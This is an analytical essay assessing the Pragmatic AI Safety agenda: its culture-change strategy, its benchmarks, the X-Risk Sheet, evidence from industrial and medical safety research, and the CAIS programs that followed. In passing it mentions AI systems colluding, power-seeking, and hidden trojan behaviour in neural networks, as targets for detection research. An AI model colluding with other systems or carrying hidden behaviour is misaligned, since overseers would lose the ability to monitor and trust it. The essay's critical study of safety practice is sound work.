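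The scholars behind this advice disagree with one another, which the essay doesn't mention. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in some complex systems, however well people ran them, while research on high-reliability organizations suggested that good habits could prevent most accidents. Leveson has criticized both schools. Their practical recommendations can also conflict. Leveson's diagram depends on well-defined channels of responsibility, whereas flexible structure encourages people to go around them. A company could do both by keeping its formal channels and protecting anyone who bypasses them in an emergency, but it would have to work out the details itself.

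### How a research field was supposed to change

The five habits are for organizations, whose managers can insist on them. A research field has no such managers, so Hendrycks and Woodside needed another way to change it. In 2022, they wrote, many machine-learning researchers rolled their eyes at any mention of alignment or safety. Someone who began with the dangers of superintelligence could lose standing or even turn people against the subject.

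Pragmatic AI Safety proposed working up a pyramid, which it described as speculative. The base is infrastructure that makes safety research easy to do, along with clear examples of such research. Incentives such as funding and prizes come next. Safety could be expected to become a norm of the field only after those were in place. The agenda saw the bottleneck as a shortage of interesting, ready-made problems and of money to pay people to work on them.

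The Center for Open Science's *Strategy for Culture Change* has a similar pyramid with five levels. The center wants scientists in all fields to register their plans before a study and share their data afterwards. Its pyramid also starts with infrastructure, a free website where scientists can do both, and each higher level depends on the ones below. But the order differs further up, where norms come before rewards. According to *Open Science*, an Issues in Science and Technology podcast episode with the center's cofounder Brian Nosek, reformers should make a better practice possible, then easy, expected, rewarding and finally required.

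The two fields started from different positions, which may justify the difference. The Center for Open Science considers transparency a value that nearly all scientists already hold, so it can strengthen the norm by making good behavior visible. For example, journals print a badge on papers whose authors share their data. Few researchers were concerned about AI safety in 2022, and a badge on safety papers would mostly have shown how rare they were. It made sense to first give people other reasons to do the work and hope that the concern would follow.

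Benchmarks were the most important part of the plan, since they suit the way machine-learning researchers already work. A benchmark is a standard test, usually a dataset and a scoring method. Automatic scoring is cheap and quick, so a graduate student can try many ideas and notice even small improvements.

To build a benchmark for a distant danger, researchers look for a smaller problem that resembles it, which the essays call a microcosm. Researchers can learn a good deal from the smaller problem even though it differs from the larger one, but if the resemblance is poor, the research may drift from its purpose.

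Hendrycks and Woodside also chose technical problems partly for their effect on culture. They favored reliability because building highly reliable systems requires people to think about rare disasters, which they can ignore if a system only has to be accurate on average. Value learning, in which an AI system learns what people care about, also needed solving, but they thought it would do less to improve the field's habits at the time. Workshops would bring together researchers working on such problems, and prizes would reward good work. Hendrycks and others later set up both.

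Another aim was to win over leading researchers. Experiments on the most advanced systems cost so much that only a few people would direct them, and influence was already concentrated. Hendrycks and Woodside looked at 26,381 researchers who had led a paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020. The top 1 percent had received 35.5 percent of the citations to such papers. Hendrycks and Woodside believed that most leading researchers were unsympathetic to safety. They wanted to persuade more of them, including in China, though they didn't explain what persuasion there would involve. They also wanted to train people who already cared about safety to become leading researchers.

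Hendrycks and Woodside warned against trying to buy support. They argued that top researchers care about more than money, noting that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, all still held university posts. This is fairly weak evidence, since Hinton also worked for Google and LeCun for Meta. If top researchers do care about more than money, prizes would probably do more to attract students and fund their time than to change the minds of famous professors. Hendrycks and Woodside relied on interesting problems to win over the professors, and advised anyone who wanted credibility to contribute much more than they complained.

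The plan addresses some of the stated reasons for the neglect of safety better than others. A benchmark helps researchers whose training hasn't prepared them for the subject, and publication at a good conference makes the subject more respectable. Neither does much about shareholders who want quick returns or optimists who dislike discussing risks at all.

Public outreach had a smaller and more delicate part. Widespread demand for safety could put pressure on companies, but the public might also demand that its own country win the AI race, and alarming campaigns could make researchers hostile. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted to shift the Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable opinions, carefully. They saw another threat in critics who argued that AI safety drew attention away from bias and inequality, and who linked it to rich donors and odd-sounding calculations about future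 people. The essay presents these critics mainly as a danger to safety culture. It doesn't discuss whether they might be allies, although they also worry about what companies reward and whom their products harm.

A reader of the third essay asked what the incentives for companies would be and who would enforce them. If one company spends more on safety while its rival spends everything on capability, the rival may win. The pyramid includes no good solution to this problem, because benchmarks and prizes can change what researchers work on but don't stop a company from ignoring the results.

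Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason to expect some effect even so. Decision-makers in a crisis tend to use whatever ideas are already available, so a method that researchers have tested for years might get into a regulation that nobody would have considered before. They also cite an estimate, from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, that about three-quarters of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Methods that arrive late may be too expensive to add or may not fit at all.

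### Keeping safety research from making AI more powerful

Funding and prestige for safety research give people a reason to describe ordinary AI research as safety research, and many may do so sincerely. This makes capabilities externalities a bigger worry.

Hendrycks and Woodside used anomaly detection as an example of how to measure the side effect. A plot in both the essay and the paper shows image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and how well they detect anomalies. More accurate models usually detect anomalies better, so a researcher can improve the safety score just by building a better classifier, which companies were going to do anyway. According to the essay, even perfect accuracy would raise the detection score to only about 88 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

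One way to write the idea is

Extra safety = Δ*s* − *b* × Δ*c*

where Δ*s* is the change in the safety score, Δ*c* is the change in capability, and *b* is how much safety normally improves with each unit of capability. Suppose *b* is 0.5. A method that raises capability by 6 points and safety by 3 adds nothing, because 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. A method that raises safety by only 2 points and leaves capability alone adds 2. A researcher who looked only at the safety scores would choose the wrong one.

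Hendrycks and Mazeika answer the objection that some safety problems can't be studied until AI is more capable by saying that plenty of neglected problems can be studied now, and that the rest of the field will make AI more capable without safety researchers' help. Some companies argue that they must stay ahead because their motives are better than their rivals'. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep a lead, and think the money spent on staying ahead might reduce risk more if it went to safety research.

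A method can also pass this test and still be useless. Adversarial training, for example, makes models less accurate. That improves the balance between safety and capability on paper, but it is also why companies avoid using it. The fourth essay acknowledges that a method that reduces capability is less likely to be used. The best safety method would leave capability roughly unchanged and cost very little.

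The X-Risk Sheet applies these ideas to individual papers. It has fifteen items: eight on long-term impact, six on the balance between safety and capability, and one for anything else. Some need a written answer and others only a tick. Authors describe the direct and diffuse effects of their work. They tick one box if the method would suffer under competitive pressure, and another if the work helps with general goals such as planning, reasoning or following clear instructions. The second box would apply to much of what AI companies do to make chatbots more helpful. Authors must also identify a way their own work could hasten danger.

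The appendix contains completed sheets for five papers. One of them, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, is by Hendrycks, Mazeika and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. They found that training a detector on varied real examples from outside its normal data made it much better at spotting kinds of anomaly it had never seen. For example, a detector whose normal data is animal pictures might also train on photographs of furniture and buildings, and then do better at noticing a medical scan.

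The direct effect listed on the sheet is reduced exposure to hazards, because a detector could reveal misuse, unexpected goals or AI systems colluding with one another. The diffuse effects Hendrycks and Mazeika list include better monitoring tools, defense in depth, fewer human errors, incident reports, audits and the study of near misses. Each is plausible, but several depend on what people do with the detector. For example, more warnings will improve a company's incident reports only if someone writes them, and the sheet has no place to record how likely that is.

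They were more specific about possible harms. Better detectors could help a totalitarian government watch its citizens. The research might also make AI more capable by improving active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it would learn most from. They considered this unlikely because the two lines of research had seldom overlapped. On the sheet for another of their papers, about moral behavior in text-based games, they admitted speeding up some widely used software to run their experiments, a small contribution to capability that most authors would probably not have thought to mention.

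The answers on diffuse effects are less revealing. Four of the five sheets list safety culture there, for papers as different as a proof about power-seeking and a method for finding hidden behavior in neural networks. The sheet on adversarial training at least includes a mechanism, which is that the paper gave the field a metric to work on. The sheet on the power-seeking proof lists only effects on safety culture and on the research community's agreement that power-seeking matters, without explaining how the paper produces them.

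## Does a better safety culture reduce accidents in other industries?

A better safety culture probably does reduce accidents in other industries, but the evidence is best for ordinary workplace injuries and much thinner for disasters, the accidents Hendrycks and Woodside care about. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the safety concepts they borrow have stood the test of time across dozens of industries. The evidence for safety culture consists of worker surveys, some trials (mostly in hospitals) and detailed histories of accidents.

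### Where the claim comes from

At a 2020 workshop on STAMP, her model of accidents as failures of control, Leveson called safety culture "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents." PAIS bases its ranking on this remark, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cite no data.

Someone who attended that workshop took a different emphasis from Leveson's talks. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020) gives the impression that accidents usually trace back to hazards the designers had failed to control. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, another introduction to STAMP, lists four systemic factors without ranking them: safety culture, the safety information system, communication among the people in control, and change over time.

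In *Designing an Effective SMS*, a tutorial on safety management systems, Leveson (2025) presents her advice as what she has learned in 45 years. She observes that some organizations have many accidents and others few or none, and she describes the cultures of those with many. In a culture of denial, for instance, people tell managers the good news they want to hear. With her experience, she may well be right. But an investigator who arrives after an accident already knows the outcome, and can probably find signs of a poor culture in almost any organization.

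Comparisons between organizations offer weak evidence that safety culture reduces accidents. The psychologist James Reason (1997) pointed out that in 1995 the risk to passengers varied 42-fold between airlines with similar aircraft and training. He thought safety culture probably explained most of this. However, airlines also differ in their wealth, their regulators and the airports they use, and one crash can greatly change a small airline's figures for a year. The US National Academies give the example of Alcoa, an aluminum company that became both very safe and very profitable under its chief executive Paul O'Neill. Alcoa shows what is possible, but people tell its story because it succeeded.

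The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, it set up a program called SUBSAFE to ensure that hulls stay watertight and crews can bring a flooding boat to the surface. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now, but it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not certified under the program. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper that applies safety science to AI, notes that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to get it back into service faster.

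SUBSAFE includes a good deal of training about past disasters, but it also changed who makes decisions. Leveson's tutorial describes how an independent technical authority sets the acceptable options, and the managers in charge of schedule and cost must choose among them. The Navy improved its equipment at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the safety gain came from culture.

### Safety climate and injuries

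Most of the numbers come from research on safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how safety is treated at work. Researchers compare the answers with accidents or injuries and report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer accidents or injuries.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of factors associated with safe behavior and accidents. The correlation with accidents and injuries was about −0.39 for the safety climate shared by a work group, but only about −0.14 for the climate as individual workers perceived it. Averaging a group's answers removes some of the noise from individual moods. A larger review, *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), covered 203 samples and 186,440 people. In every industry it examined, a supportive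 environment, which includes safety climate, helped explain safety outcomes.

However, injuries can also change the climate. A worker who sees a colleague lose a finger may decide that management doesn't care about safety, and say so in the next survey. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies by whether climate or injuries came first. An organization's climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, and injuries predicted later climate at least as strongly, at about −0.29. An accident can instead improve the climate if it frightens managers into taking safety seriously.

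A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If climate and injury rates both follow a bell curve, the chance that the workplace with the better climate also has fewer injuries is

½ + arcsin(0.24) / π ≈ 0.58

where a coin toss would give 0.5. That could still be worth having across thousands of workplaces, but it is a poor guide to any one of them.

Another problem arises when the same questionnaire covers both climate and accidents. People who are unhappy at work may remember more accidents and also rate their managers worse, which would produce a correlation even if climate and accidents didn't affect each other. Beus and colleagues also found that some surveys measured things other than climate, and that this inflated the results. Official injury records avoid part of the problem, but a company with a bad culture may discourage people from reporting injuries, and could then look safer than a company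 where people report them.

Prospective studies, which measure safety climate first and then track accidents, are a better test than retrospective ones, which ask about accidents that have already happened. Clarke (2006), in *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance*, found that the link between climate and accidents held up consistently across workplaces only in prospective studies. This is some evidence against reverse causation, which should show up mainly in retrospective studies. But a third factor could still cause both. Old machinery in a mine, for example, may lead miners to rate the safety climate poorly and also cause more injuries the next year. Clarke also found that climate was more closely related to how people said they behaved than to whether they had accidents.

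Almost all of this evidence concerns falls, cuts and similar injuries, because they are common enough to count. A company can prevent these and still be at risk of a disaster. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving personal injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe, when that rate was a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion. An AI company could make a similar mistake by taking a drop in rude or inaccurate answers from its chatbot as a sign that it had dangerous behavior under control.

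Nuclear power is closer to the relevant case. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed workers at 63 nuclear sites, nearly all of those in the US, and found that sites with better safety culture scores tended to do better on several measures of performance. These measures included unplanned shutdowns but not meltdowns, because none occurred at the plants in the study.

### What happened when people tried to change it

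An experiment can show more than a survey because the researchers decide which groups get the better culture. In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002), the psychologist Dov Zohar gave supervisors at an equipment maintenance center weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Minor injuries fell in their groups and more workers wore earplugs, while groups whose supervisors got no feedback did not change. This is some of the clearest evidence that managers' behavior affects injuries. The intervention was also cheap, but the study covered one site and minor injuries.

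Hospitals have run far larger programs. The best known is the Keystone project in Michigan, which Pronovost, Needham and colleagues described in 2006. Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central line into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. The project asked staff at 103 intensive care units to follow five practices, such as washing their hands and taking the line out as soon as the patient no longer needed it. To try to change the culture, it also taught staff about the science of safety, had a senior executive work with each unit, and let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within 18 months the average infection rate fell by about four-fifths.

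The project had no control group. England later copied it in a program called Matching Michigan and introduced it to groups of hospitals at different times. Infections fell by more than half, but Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2013) found that the decline did not speed up after a hospital's staff received the training. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care also fell. English hospitals were already improving for other reasons, and part of Michigan's improvement may have had similar causes.

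Surgical checklists have had a similar history. The World Health Organization's list has 19 items for a surgical team to check aloud, such as the patient's identity and whether they have had antibiotics. Team members also introduce themselves, partly so that a nurse will find it easier to speak up later. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the list at eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell by almost half. Ontario then had nearly all its hospitals adopt checklists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals before and after adoption, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

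| Program | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan intensive care | Infections per 1,000 days with a line | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| English adult intensive care | Infections per 1,000 days with a line | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Checklist, eight hospitals | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Checklist, eight hospitals | Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Checklist, Ontario | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Checklist, Ontario | Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

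The margin of error in the Ontario result runs from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, so the checklist may have had a small benefit. But the result rules out anything like the halving that the eight hospitals reported, at least for a checklist introduced in this way. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it almost every time, but a team can tick every box without anyone listening. Leveson calls this a culture of compliance, in which people assume that following the regulations will lead to acceptable results.

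Researchers surveyed staff at the eight hospitals and found that their average score for safety attitudes rose from 3.91 to 4.01 on a five-point scale. The hospitals where attitudes improved most also had the largest falls in complications. This is consistent with better attitudes reducing complications, but there were only eight hospitals, and staff may start to feel better about safety because they see fewer patients suffer complications.

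In a Norwegian trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), surgical departments at two hospitals began using the checklist in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent of operations. An earlier controlled study at one of these hospitals had found that the checklist had only a limited effect on safety culture there. It seems that a good procedure can work without first changing how people think. This weakens the case for putting culture first, although PAIS would count a checklist as a useful diffuse factor in its own right.

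### The loss of *Challenger*

None of these trials could show how culture contributes to a rare disaster, so safety researchers study individual cases closely. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, one of them a backup, and the rubber had stiffened in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated the stiffening at a public hearing by dipping a piece of the rubber into iced water.

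NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that the seals did not work as designed. Gas first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttle had come back safely, and engineers calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When they found worse damage, they studied it and raised the limit on what they would accept. In 1985, they discovered that gas had burned through a primary ring and reached the backup. NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint before each flight.

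The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and she rejected the popular account that they knowingly broke them to meet a schedule. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before, and people who saw only part of the evidence had no reason to think anything was badly wrong.

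The evening before the launch, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their data. Gas had leaked past a seal on the 53°F flight, but also on one at 75°F, so the link with temperature looked weak. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Nobody told the NASA officials with the final say on the launch that the engineers had objected.

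The data were better than anyone in the discussion realized. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged seals and had not compared them with the undamaged ones. By the count of the presidential commission that investigated, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

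C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626

or about 1 in 300. A better graph might have stopped the launch, and it would have needed no change in culture. But culture affected what counted as a good argument. NASA normally asked engineers to prove that a launch was safe. That night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe, and a worried engineer's judgment did not count as proof.

The backup seal may have made things worse. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that it gave the decision-makers false confidence that the shuttle would survive if the first seal failed. A spare part protects against random failures, but the cold affected both seals.

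The aftermath supports the case for diffuse factors better than the accident itself. NASA made an excellent direct fix by redesigning the joint, which never failed again in 110 more flights. But in 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off since the early flights, and NASA had again got used to it. The investigating board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the *Challenger* disaster. Dulac and colleagues mention that before *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA sent shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station, while its managers were still saying that safety came first.

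Still, two disasters at one agency can't show how often normalization of deviance leads to disaster. At any time, more than 3,000 of the shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical components had waivers that let it fly with problems unresolved, and almost none of those problems led to a disaster. Histories of disasters also leave out organizations that were careless but lucky. Measuring the danger would require comparing the accident rates of organizations that normalized deviance with the rates of those that didn't.

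### Can good habits prevent the worst accidents?

Perrow thought that accidents are unavoidable in some systems. He developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly affects others. When a system has both, small failures can combine and spread before operators work out what is happening. Perrow called the results "normal accidents," meaning that they result from the system's own structure. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be terrible enough.

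Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

PAIS recommends the habits of high-reliability organizations. Researchers who study these organizations seemed to have found counterexamples to Perrow's theory in aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US military's handling of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the record to favor the high-reliability view, but found a long series of near misses that fitted Perrow's better. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage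 alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for takeoff. Pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons and were on the runway when an officer stopped them.

Both sides can cite this story as evidence, because the alarm system caused the danger, as Perrow would predict, and an alert officer ended it. No bomb exploded in any of Sagan's cases, so the argument is partly about whether skill or luck prevented an explosion.

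Dulac and colleagues criticize both schools. They think Perrow was right about complexity and coupling but too pessimistic about what engineers can do. He considered only redundancy, but engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or simplify the system. Engineers also don't have to foresee every possible accident. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

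Dulac and colleagues' criticism of high-reliability research matters more for PAIS. One researcher classified an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that nearly every dangerous organization still in business would qualify. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity, and by that measure, landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous. They also deny that the organizations in these studies were complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier has authority only to stop a landing, and in peacetime the pilot can go around and try again. Above all, these organizations understood their technology almost completely.

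AI companies can't yet explain in detail why a large model does what it does, which makes them more like the shuttle program than an aircraft carrier. A company might copy a carrier's habits faithfully and still miss a danger because nobody knew enough to recognize it. This is a reason to be cautious about the five habits, but hardly a reason to ignore them. Dulac and colleagues themselves say that aircraft carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organizations should copy much of it.

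They insist, however, that reliability is different from safety. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during its descent and produced a signal that its software mistook for touchdown. The software shut down the engines, and the craft crashed even though every part had worked as designed. A company whose staff all do their jobs reliably can have the same kind of accident if the jobs don't fit together.

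Leveson proposes changing the design and management of the whole system, including its culture. According to MIT's summary of a paper she published in January 2026, industries such as aviation have used this approach to cut accident rates significantly. The summary contrasts the approach with high-reliability practice. Aviation has become much safer, but aircraft, training, regulation and accident investigation all improved over the same decades, so its record is better evidence for changing the whole system than for putting culture first.

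### Is culture something a manager can change?

Reason described a dispute among social scientists over whether culture is something an organization has or something it is. On the first view, managers might replace a bad culture with a better one, as they would replace a computer system. On the second, culture is the way an organization's people work and think together, so managers are part of it and can't simply order a new one.

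The sociologist Susan Silbey criticized the first view in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), a review of how people talk about safety and culture. She noted that writers often invoke culture to explain system-wide failures, then measure it by the attitudes of individual workers, often those with the least authority. This leaves out power and conflict. If a technician keeps quiet because the last person who complained lost her job, a workshop on speaking up is aimed at the wrong person. "Poor safety culture" can also be an empty explanation when the only evidence for it is the accident it is supposed to explain.

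Citing Silbey, Kroll and colleagues warn in their paper on AI against treating culture as an operating system that someone can install. In their view, culture affects which actions people can take and regard as legitimate, but does not by itself make those actions happen. For instance, a culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that prevents a crash depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept the cost of a canceled flight.

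They are also skeptical of individual remedies. Experiments have found that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effects when everybody knows that the dissent is part of the procedure. Finding a problem is not enough either. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates rose.

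Kroll and colleagues' best positive example comes from software. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers, who agree with management in advance on how much downtime a service may have. If downtime exceeds this "error budget," the company delays new features until the service is more reliable. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately made difficult. Kroll and colleagues argue that this works because leaders commit themselves before they face pressure to launch. They add that downtime loses customers, so the company already has a reason to limit it. Where safety conflicts with even a company's long-term interests, they think the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

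Kroll and colleagues also fault work on existential risk for ignoring safety science. They say writers on AI safety often assume AI is too new for old safety concepts to work, and cite a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others as an example. They would rather study harms from AI systems already in use, and they reject treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself.

As a criticism of PAIS, this is partly out of date. Kroll and colleagues do not discuss the essays or the paper with Mazeika, all of which came out in 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already drawn on Leveson and Perrow, rejected the search for a single root cause and called safety an emergent property, meaning a property of a whole system rather than of its parts. The two papers closely agree on these points.

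Kroll and colleagues disagree with PAIS about what to do next. Under PAIS, researchers would build benchmarks and work on safety features, in the hope that the field's culture will follow. Kroll and colleagues think people too easily mistake a good score for a safe system, and they would start by asking who has the authority to stop a release. *Challenger* and Ontario both give them some support, since the engineers' objections did not stop the launch and the hospitals' adoption of the checklist did not significantly reduce deaths or complications. SUBSAFE, the strongest success, gave safety staff real authority.

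But Kroll and colleagues have not shown that their own approach reduces accidents in AI either. They admit that researchers have hardly tested whether documents describing datasets and models make anyone safer, and that studies of psychological safety, the freedom to speak up without fear, more often measure productivity than accidents. Much of their case consists of famous disasters, and any such collection is biased towards failures. They also follow Leveson in saying that extra controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system. This is difficult in AI because, although a company can draw a clear diagram of its managers, testers and monitors, nobody can yet draw one of the neural network they are trying to control.

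## Which programs, courses and institutions followed?

Hendrycks and Woodside started carrying out their plan at about the time they published it. By May 5, 2022, Woodside was already taking applications for a summer course in machine-learning safety. Within about a year, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had run a workshop and several competitions, hired a group of philosophers and opened a computing cluster. The same few people wrote the essays and ran most of these programs, so it is slightly misleading to say that the programs "followed", as if the essays had inspired them.

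Later projects are harder to classify. The table grades each one by who ran it and what they wanted it to achieve, regardless of whether it succeeded.

| Program | What it was | Began | Link to PAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | Paid summer course for undergraduates | 2022 | Carries out the agenda |
| Intro to ML Safety | Online course with study groups | 2022 | Carries out the agenda |
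| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | Research meeting with prizes | 2022 | Carries out the agenda |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Contest to find hidden behavior in neural networks | 2022 | Carries out the agenda |
| Compute cluster | Free computing power for safety researchers | 2023 | Carries out the agenda |
| SafeBench | $250,000 in prizes for safety benchmarks | 2024 | Carries out the agenda |
| Textbook and its course | Introduction for non-specialists | 2024 | Carries out the agenda for a wider audience |
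| Philosophy Fellowship | Seven months of conceptual research | 2023 | Same people, other aims |
| Statement on AI Risk | One-sentence public warning | 2023 | Same people, other aims |
| SB 1047 and SB 53 | California bills on advanced AI | 2024, 2025 | Same people, other aims |
| Team Human | Public campaign to slow AI down | 2026 | Same people, other aims |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US government research grants | 2023 | Separate institution, with signs of Hendrycks's influence |
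| Systemic AI Safety Grants | UK government research grants | 2024 | Separate origin |

### The center's first aims

The center's early goals were nearly the same as those of the essays. Oliver Zhang, who founded the center with Hendrycks, published a recruitment post as Oliver Z. It described the world the center hoped for, in which most machine-learning researchers know the arguments for risk from AI and a significant proportion work directly on safety. The Center for AI Safety's *About Us* page, written when it had fourteen employees and collaborators, gives its mission as doing technical research and promoting safety among researchers. The page also lists the framework behind the X-Risk Sheet among Hendrycks's earlier projects.

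According to an early description by the Center for AI Safety, the center's staff would also expand successful projects and make them repeatable, and stop the others and try something else. This rule is sensible but requires a way to tell which projects succeed, and the center later commissioned models to do this.

### Sixty-three graduates

ML Safety Scholars was the first big test of whether the center could train people. Students watched university lectures on machine learning and deep learning, then took a new safety course by Hendrycks. Most of this material was free to anyone, but the program added deadlines, teaching assistants and a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 for students who skipped the final project. Woodside, who managed the program, planned for nine weeks but needed ten.

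Woodside later reported that more than 450 people applied and he admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The application form had warned that the work would take 30 to 40 hours a week, but many students assumed this was an exaggeration. Women's odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times those of men. Woodside also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which surprised him because he had naively thought that people involved in effective altruism wouldn't do it.

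All 63 graduates filled in an anonymous survey, which was required for their final payment. Of these, 44 (70 percent) said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. The survey left out everyone who quit, and if none of them changed their minds, the figure for the whole intake is about 42 percent. Woodside said the real test would be what students were doing later, and planned another survey for the following spring.

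The program was a narrow test of the agenda. Woodside advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong and through effective altruist groups, and only a small group of those he admitted had no background in effective altruism. It mostly gave technical skills to students who were already sympathetic to AI safety. The essays did call for that, but they also made the bolder claim that interesting problems would attract researchers who did not share that concern, and the program provided little evidence on this.

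The students also didn't spend much time on diffuse factors. The deep-learning assignments were so hard that the safety part shrank from a planned three weeks to about two. The original schedule covered accident models and robustness in one week, and systemic safety and a discussion of existential risk in another.

The money came from a grant program of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, a few months after the students finished. Its bankruptcy lawyers later asked a court for permission to investigate about $6.5 million the exchange had paid the center that year. Woodside had written about future cohorts, but the center moved to a cheaper format. The loss of its funder is an obvious possible reason, though the dropout rate and the 30 hours a week Woodside spent on administration also contributed.

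The replacement was Intro to ML Safety. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang (posting as TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) wrote that newcomers needed a course because interest in the field was not enough. They thought a newcomer handed a list of posts and papers would struggle to understand the existing work. The lectures went online for anyone to use, and people who wanted more support could apply for discussion groups, mentoring and a small stipend.

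### What the course teaches about risk

The lectures begin with risk analysis from other industries, before covering particular safety methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list each part of a system, the ways it could fail and what would happen next. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, with measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the damage on the right. The Swiss cheese model shows protections as slices with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The course explains that all three treat causes as more or less linear, then introduces Leveson's STAMP as an alternative that can account for feedback.

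An engineer from the oil and gas industry took the course and reviewed it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The review is useful because the engineer had used such methods at work, though they had no experience of machine learning. They liked the practical approach and thought the summary of accident models was a great overview. But STAMP did not seem to come up again after it was introduced, and the engineer struggled to see why the course included it when AI had not yet had any large accident to investigate.

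Engineers also use a method based on STAMP to look for hazards before anything goes wrong, which answers the complaint about relevance. The complaint about follow-through is more serious, because STAMP is the part of the course closest to the sociotechnical pillar, and students who never apply it will probably remember the image classifiers instead. It would have helped to have them diagram the layers of control around an AI company and look for missing arrows.

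The reviewer also objected to the course's own Swiss cheese diagram, whose slices are systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment. The reviewer argued that a stronger safety culture makes a whole system safer but isn't a barrier. Woodside replied that some kinds of systemic safety are barriers, such as preventing attackers from stealing a model's secrets. He is right about security, but safety culture is different because it affects whether people maintain all the barriers.

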